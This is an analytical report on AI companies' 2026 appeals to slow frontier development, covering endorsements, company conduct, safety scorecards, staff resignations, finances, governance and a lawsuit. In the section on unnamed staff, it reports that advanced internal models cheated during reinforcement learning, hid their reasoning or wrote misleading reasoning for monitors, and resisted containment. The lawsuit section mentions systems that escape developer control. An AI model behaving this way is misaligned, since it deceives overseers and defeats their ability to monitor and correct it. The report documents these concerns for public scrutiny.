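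Amodei sensibly put verification before agreement, addressing a gap that Favaro and Clark had pointed out in June, though outside evaluators do not slow development by themselves. His essay also gives no figure for how much Anthropic should slow down, so outsiders had no target to measure the company against.

### Endorsements and objections

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the first two endorsements on the day the essay appeared. Hassabis agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), and Microsoft's leaders made a similar call. This was a large change from 2023. But the endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular speed, and they soon became evidence in the antitrust suit against four of the companies.

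Trent, a critic who regards talk of existential risk as marketing for Anthropic, emphasised that Amodei had not asked for a stop or a pause in training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning. In a shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf argued that banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish the banks, while an evaluator such as METR cannot punish Anthropic. Karpf is right about the difference in power, but an evaluator could still warn the public if its agreement with the company allowed it to publish its findings.

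The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, opposing the second step at least in the form the companies wanted. It did not object to holding models back, however. During June and July, it had restricted frontier models and released them selectively, with few rules and little transparency, as Nolan describes. Anthropic suspended its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. None of the appeals for a slowdown interrupted Anthropic's sales of its best models, as the export controls did. Hanley and Rao, who oppose the exemption, proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington offers better leadership.

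The industry was divided too. Zuckerberg refused to join the September call. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to GPT-6 Astra by announcing that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Investors were meanwhile funding research on AI that improves itself, which Pachocki wanted to approach with extreme caution. 杨's *AI面临失控？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists two examples, $650 million for a laboratory called Recursive Superintelligence and $50 million for Inherent, whose chief scientist had signed the July letter.

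Chinese developers would have to take part in any global agreement, and the appeals gave them little reason to. One reply, the September opinion piece *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; "We must not be frightened by Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' theory") on Huxiu, argues that a slowdown would prevent whoever is behind from ever catching up, and that international standards and audits would turn the American lead into law. It says China should keep its own pace and treat safety as a skill to develop instead of a brake. It also points out that Pachocki wanted everyone to slow down while insisting that OpenAI stay at the front, and predicts that OpenAI will stay at the front without the slowdown happening.

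This was commentary, not Chinese government policy, but Amodei had given its readers some reason for suspicion by writing that coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That reassures investors and American officials but gives China little reason to agree. A global agreement would probably have to let Chinese companies narrow the gap or offer them something else of value.

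### What the companies did next

By early December, no group of companies or countries had announced a joint slowdown. This is how the statements of 2026 compare with the companies' conduct:

| Period | Statements | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic wants the option of a pause | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July and August | Staff letter | OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face attack, then restarts its largest run; Anthropic signs a large computing deal |
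| 1–12 September | Essays by Pachocki and Amodei, with endorsements | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |
| Rest of September | OpenAI proposes that developers document the safety of training runs | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, stops training its latest models after an incident, and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October to mid-November | Anthropic warns investors of existential risk | Anthropic publishes its share filing and releases Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
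| Late November | Amodei proposes a legal speed limit | Anthropic sells its shares and postpones a pretraining run |

OpenAI stopped some training in July and August and restarted its largest run on 28 August. It published Pachocki's essay nine days later, so the essay cannot have caused the pause. The Hugging Face attack and the test results for Astra explain both the pause and much of the essay.

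OpenAI's summer pause also weakens the claim, made by people on every side at the time, that no lab could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this view as a consensus, and the July letter referred to the intense pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. Within weeks, OpenAI revealed that it had stopped some of its training while its rivals continued, and it went on to release the model that Huang celebrated. A lab could evidently pause briefly on its own, though the consensus may still hold for a pause of many months.

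After Amodei's essay, OpenAI made two more decisions that look like restraint when it halted training in September and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Each decision had a more direct cause than the essay. An incident led to the halt, and poor test results led to the cancellation. The September statements may still have made both decisions easier to explain in public.

Anthropic's pretraining delay, which had no such trigger, came eleven weeks after Amodei wrote that companies must slow down. Anthropic simultaneously announced a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research, which was also a direct attempt to slow how quickly AI improves AI.

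Both measures are small compared with what Amodei said was needed. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimate, even the 14-day wait, the more effective of the two, would gain only 2% to 4% of that time. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which can't slow the whole field alone, but it shows how much of the plan depended on other companies and governments.

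### Outside evaluators and proposed laws

Companies made the most visible progress on giving outside evaluators access. METR's work inside Anthropic and the pilot OpenAI announced in November both fit Amodei's first step, though the pilot does not give evaluators a permanent right of access.

METR needed such access to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and the finding is awkward for a company calling for slower progress. An evaluator with continuing access could repeat the measurement in 2027, which would be a much better test of Amodei's call than counting product launches.

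By the end of November, Amodei had turned the September plan into proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. This was a step towards precision, because a law that set a waiting period in days would give companies a rule that outsiders could check. Such a law would also avoid the antitrust problem. But the proposals needed support from a government that had already refused the companies' request for help.

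### Computing and growth

A company's computing purchases show what it expects to do in a year or two. In early August, a week after Amodei and several of his co-founders signed the July letter, Anthropic agreed to a $10 billion computing deal with an AI cloud start-up, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic would have had less reason to sign the deal if it expected to train much less. But the deal doesn't prove that Anthropic intended to train faster, because the chips could serve customers or run safety research.

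OpenAI gave up sales when it closed its ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers, but it did so because it lacked chips, not for safety. A company with more paying demand than it can serve is under strong pressure to buy more chips, which it could use for training when demand falls.

Anthropic also continued with its share sale. Karpf cited this in September as a sign that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the listing. Anthropic could reply that money from shareholders pays for safety work as well as growth. The listing still shows that the company planned to keep expanding while it asked the industry to slow down.

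### Whether releases slowed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was still new in July. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, in mid-November. The gap would have been shorter if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI was therefore probably right that its stricter requirements had slowed its releases, but the delay came from one failed model, and the company also released two smaller models in the weeks after Amodei's essay.

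Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 between late September and mid-November. The two companies' releases show no sign that either adopted a much slower schedule after 12 September. The other endorsers do not appear to have announced a delay like Anthropic's, and Microsoft has not paused its superintelligence research.

However, release dates are a poor measure of how companies responded because they reflect decisions made months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have started training their autumn models before the September essays appeared. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected new models soon and that its training delay would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. A slowdown that started in September would mostly affect models released in 2027.

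Release counts are also an unreliable measure of a slowdown, because companies choose what to call a new model and how much to change between releases. A company that halved its research speed but halved the progress in each release would launch models as often as before.

### Training that nobody can see

Developers rarely announce when they start a training run, how much computing it uses or when they cancel it. Favaro and Clark considered training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. A company could therefore publicly support a slowdown while secretly accelerating, or its leaders could quietly scale back out of fear and receive no credit for it.

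Outsiders also cannot see why a company stops a training run. 刘 reports that some readers of OpenAI's August announcement suspected that laboratories would start citing safety to explain training that had gone badly. OpenAI published enough about Astra's tests to make this unlikely in its own case. The suspicion would be harder to answer for a run that stopped before producing a model, and Anthropic postponed its run before it had begun.

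Even complete records would not show how fast each company would have moved if it had not held back. AI was speeding up the companies' research throughout 2026, so each of them might have held back and still moved faster in December than in June. For example, if AI doubled a company's pace and its leaders gave up a fifth of the new speed, the company would still be moving 1.6 times as fast as before. A before-and-after comparison would show it accelerating, even though it was moving more slowly than it could have.

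Researchers normally judge the effect of a promise by comparing companies that made it with companies that did not. That comparison is difficult here because almost every leading American developer supported the September call, and Meta, the main exception, was behind the leaders. If the endorsers' progress slowed relative to Meta's during 2027, that would be only weak evidence that the call had worked, because one company's progress can change for many reasons, including a failed model or a successful hire.

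Large changes in the pace of development are easier to detect from the public record than small ones. If the whole industry had stopped training, or even one of the two leading companies had stopped for long, there would have been cancelled computing contracts, accounts from staff and a gap in new models. No such signs had become public by early December. Research could easily have slowed by 10% or 20%, or sped up, without being noticed.

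## Studies that score companies on their safety promises

Several groups of researchers have systematically compared what AI companies publish with what they promised, and scored the results. Outsiders can make this comparison even though they can't watch a training run.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect the models' weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments did not include any conditions under which a company would stop development.

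In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question with written criteria. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence that it met the criteria, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as the one to protect children.

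The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues report the average score as both 17% and 23%, because they list Palantir, a data analysis company, at 0% in the text and 100% in the table. With only 16 companies, that discrepancy shifts the average by six percentage points. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report faults.

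The highest average score was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies got full marks by default because they made no models that produce audio or images. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

### How Anthropic lost a point

The companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to show that only staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Controls on access to data or code did not count.

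The scorers gave Anthropic a zero on access to its model weights because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic earned the other two points for weight security through its cybersecurity practices and a programme to detect insider threats, so it scored 67% in that area.

Anthropic got a zero because the scorers found no public statement ruling out that every employee could copy the weights, not because they found that every employee could. One clear sentence ruling this out would have given Anthropic 25 points, the same as OpenAI.

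A company could keep a promise and still score zero for it, because the scoring counts only published evidence and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The method does treat companies equally, since each can raise its score by disclosing more.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scores the safety frameworks themselves. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It marks each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

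Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for setting a threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Microsoft's framework has the plainest promise to pause of any major developer, yet it scored only 18%, partly because it includes little about how the company identifies risks. A framework's total score is therefore a poor guide to how firmly the company has promised to pause. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which the researchers disclose, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

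Rankings also depend on what the raters count. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026 edition) covers more of what companies do. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included press reports, lawsuits, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the American scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

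Anthropic came first with a C+. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the first edition, published in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

Eight companies scored in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) were scored again the following July. Seven received lower scores, and only Meta improved. Some of the changes were trivial. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but its conduct may not explain all of the drop, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use and xAI did not answer the survey.

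The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B− in July, the highest of any company. The reviewers liked its detailed thresholds, responsible officer and use of outside reviews. The grade combines many practices, so it could rise even though Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

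### Late and missing reports

Some broken promises are easy to document because they had a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories and gave six an F and none higher than a B−, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. At the end of 2025, Stelling and colleagues still listed six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026.

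Other companies released models without the safety report that normally comes with them. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not publish a report until August. Grok 4's hacking scores exceeded capability thresholds that had appeared in an earlier draft of xAI's framework but not in the final version.

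Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

Both explanations depend on which models a promise covers. OpenAI's is fairly convincing because the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google's is weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best models in the world and was already available to the public. A three-week delay does little harm by itself, but it meant that nobody outside the company could check the safety tests before people started using the model.

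### Whether companies that warn more score better

The scores for seven companies, next to what their leaders have said, are:

| Company | Leaders' position on extreme risk | White House promises | Safety framework | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 10–25% chance of catastrophe | 80% | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman has warned of extinction since 2015 | 83% | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
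| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement | 77% (Google) | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Suleyman promised to stop if AI might escape control | 73% | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | Zuckerberg refused to join calls for a slowdown | 67% | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Musk: 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | Did not sign | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Leaders play down the risk | Did not sign | None published | Not rated | 0.33 |

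Anthropic and OpenAI fit the idea that companies which warn more also behave better, and so does Mistral. xAI clearly does not.

The July index ranks nine companies, which is too few to settle whether those that warn most strongly rank higher. Suppose the three strongest warners are Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which came first, second and seventh. If the rankings were random, the places of any three companies would add up to ten or less, as these do, about 13% of the time (11 of the 84 possible combinations). Counting Google DeepMind as a fourth strong warner cuts the figure to about 6%, so one debatable judgement about one company can halve the probability of such a result arising by chance.

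The index also partly counts warnings as good conduct. One of its indicators measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a chief executive can improve the company's grade by speaking about them. The highest-scoring companies also differ from the rest in ways other than their warnings. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's members include Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so money and large policy teams could explain much of the gap.

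A leader's warnings may not reflect the company's policy. The index's reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public statements with Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Musk personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but xAI stayed silent on most policy questions.

### Objections to the scoring

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to indicators that reward control over how people use a model. But customers can also remove safeguards, and Meta published a safety framework while releasing open weights.

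Other companies disagree with the scorers about what a promise required. Meta thought it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Cohere left the risk of AI acting autonomously out of its framework because it considered the research too immature. Under SaferAI's criteria, such an omission counts as a gap, although Cohere was open about its reasons.

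As Axios pointed out, the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still manage its models carefully. The reviewers' opinions affect the grades more than the ranking, because a strict panel can still be equally strict with every company.

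### Published documents and decisions to stop

All three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety and has to assume official reports are true. None of its 37 indicators counts how often a company has delayed a model or stopped training. A company would get no credit for quietly cancelling a dangerous model, but it could score well by publishing an excellent policy before anyone knew whether the company would follow it.

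The studies also don't cover later events. The index's evidence ended in early June 2026, weeks before OpenAI first paused training. The White House study ended in 2024, and SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the unilateral promise to pause.

Better data would be of limited help because companies rarely pause development. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest scores and account for nearly all the known cases of a company holding back, but that could be because they publish more than most rivals.

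## Staff accounts, finances and lawsuits

Published policies and scores rarely reveal what executives argued about before releasing or withholding a model. People who worked at the company can sometimes describe those arguments, and its financial accounts show how much money depended on the decision.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they owed their duty to its mission of benefiting humanity. On paper, they could have stopped OpenAI's research altogether.

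Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. They had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was a fight between safety and profit, as it is often described. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate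 information about the company's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the dispute was partly about safety, because the board could not have halted a dangerous project without knowing about it.

An earlier dispute between Toner, an OpenAI director, and Altman, its chief executive, is better evidence of commercial pressure. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper on costly signals that praised Anthropic for holding back its first version of Claude and criticised how OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. According to the New York Times, Altman complained that the paper could hurt OpenAI while the FTC was investigating the company.

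The directors never ordered a pause, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board did. They also gave almost no public explanation, which left employees with little to weigh against their jobs and shares. A board that halted a training run over a documented test failure might keep more of its staff. But the crisis did show that legal control gives a board little power if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere.

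### Researchers who resigned

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. In July 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

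Leike's account is valuable because outsiders could compare it with a specific promise. It also describes how commercial pressure could affect safety work even if no executive decided that safety was unimportant. Safety researchers and product teams needed the same chips, and only the product teams brought in revenue. Leike joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, within two weeks, so he had a reason to favor it, but he made the complaint before he announced the move.

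In the same month, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms and Altman apologised. Former employees' silence before then was very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone.

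According to Fox Business, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon blamed this argument about a reckless competitor, rather than greed. Coxon had heard colleagues use the argument and had stopped believing it. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Fox Business asked both companies for comment and printed no reply from either.

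The two resignations suggest different remedies. Giving safety researchers more chips, or a fixed share that product teams could not take, would have resolved much of Leike's complaint. It would not address Coxon's, since a company can fund safety research generously and still race its competitors. The two researchers may not have attended the meetings where executives discussed revenue, so their accounts are better evidence of how the companies treated research than of the reasons for that treatment.

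### What unnamed staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

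The sources described two technical reasons for alarm: more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

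OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining, six days before Amodei announced one. If it was the same delay, Mills's article did not cause it, because Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared.

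Neither reply denied that the internal models were hard to control. Anthropic's answer also undermines the idea of keeping models internal as a compromise.

Readers cannot check what jobs unnamed sources hold, whether they have a grievance or whether they have seen the tests themselves. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies. Judging by the share of staff who signed the July letter, the companies employ about 16,000 people in total, so his two dozen sources would be well under 1% of staff even if all were employees. Contented employees also have little reason to call a reporter. "Many" could therefore mean a large minority or a few teams that talk to each other.

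However, employees mostly have financial reasons to stay silent. Those who own shares lose money if investors conclude that the company cannot sell its best models, and they could lose their jobs if their employer identified them. A few might enjoy describing their work as too powerful for the public, but that doesn't explain well why employees would want training to stop. The fear about executives is the weakest part of the report because it is a prediction about what they will choose, not an account of a choice they made. The claims about hidden reasoning are much stronger because OpenAI had already published similar findings about GPT-6 Astra.

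### What holding back would cost Anthropic

The figures in Anthropic's share filing make it possible to estimate the financial cost of restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, after growing about 144% in the second. Operating expenses rose faster than revenue, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

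Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion under long contracts, most of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the $895 billion equals roughly 13 years of revenue.

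Suppose that holding back new models stopped Anthropic's growth for one quarter. This example assumes that revenue would otherwise have grown by another 47% and that all of the growth would have come from new models. Revenue would then be $17 billion instead of $25 billion, so the company would forgo about $8 billion while its spending commitments remained. If growth then resumed at the same rate, Anthropic would stay a quarter behind its original path and the gap would widen. The cost depends heavily on how fast the company would have grown:

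| Quarterly growth without the hold | Revenue forgone in the first quarter | Revenue forgone over three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 25% | $4.3 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 47% | $8.0 billion | $37.0 billion |

The bottom row is close to a worst case. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for most of the second quarter of 2026, yet its revenue more than doubled that quarter. While customers wait for a better model, they can buy more of an existing one, but they can also switch to a rival. Competition was already hurting Anthropic in the third quarter, when price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

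Forgone revenue is also larger than forgone profit. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges, $8 billion in sales would produce about $1.2 billion in profit. The loss would be between the two figures, because serving fewer customers would save some money, but the company would still have to pay for computing power it has already ordered.

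Anthropic could afford to pause for a few months. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion in its share sale. A quarter without growth would cost about 5% of the September figure, even if all the forgone revenue were profit.

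A pause of several years would be harder to afford. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, a hypothetical schedule, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, well above its current annual revenue. It could sell spare computing power to others, but it would still need to grow. Executives who sign such contracts limit how long they can later afford to pause, years before they see any test results that would justify a pause.

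Anthropic's business plan adds to the pressure. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and rivals will beat it if it fails. Investors have therefore bought shares in a company whose plan depends on the process Hubinger fears most.

OpenAI has postponed its share sale and does not publish comparable quarterly accounts. In November 2025, Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years and expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. Both figures are out of date, but they imply commitments of about 70 times annual revenue, compared with 13 times for Anthropic a year later. OpenAI still paused some training in the summer of 2026, so even very large commitments do not rule out a short pause.

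### Who could order a stop

Shareholders who dislike an expensive pause can normally vote out the directors who allowed it, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Control rests instead with the holders of two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders own the other through a company, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on most remaining matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains that as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.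 Directors would therefore have a strong legal basis for giving up profit for safety.

The trust's special share does not let it halt a training run directly, so it would have to persuade the directors, or replace them until the board gave the order. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it probably could not impose a long pause that both groups opposed. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their own share, its vote follows the split among public shareholders. A disagreement among the founders over an expensive pause could therefore give investors a say that they otherwise lack, at least on questions that go to a shareholder vote.

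In October, the trustees were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to accept a loss. But none of them comes from AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would depend on the company's staff or outside evaluators to tell them a model was dangerous, much as OpenAI's directors depended on Altman in 2023.

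OpenAI's safety committee has the most explicit power to stop a release. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025, and also agreed that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions. However, the foundation still has a financial interest in the business, since it owned about a quarter of it after the restructuring.

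Google and Microsoft have ordinary boards without a trust or a controlling nonprofit. Their directors could order a pause, since American courts rarely overrule directors who reasonably believe that a decision serves the company in the long run. Microsoft's shareholders could then replace its directors at the next annual meeting. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes, so they could keep a pause in place or end it.

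No trust, foundation, safety committee or board at these companies has publicly ordered a pause. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic announced all the holds of 2026 as company decisions. A board could have pressed for a hold in private, but the public has little reason to rely on an overseer that never discloses whether it has used its power. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

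### A lawsuit that quotes the warnings

Courts can also order companies to stop. On 12 November 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had that day, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from independently directing research into more capable ones.

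The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two concern research into recursive self-improvement and into building AI that equals or surpasses people. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal claim for harm to the health or comfort of a whole community.

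Under this law, private plaintiffs can win an order to stop a practice but not damages. They must show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. One plaintiff, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes the claim more plausible.

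Companies sued over dangerous products usually say that they could not have foreseen the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) counters that defence in advance, taking much of its evidence from statements by the companies' leaders. It cites Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", and Anthropic's doubt that insurers could cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs write that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" about the danger.

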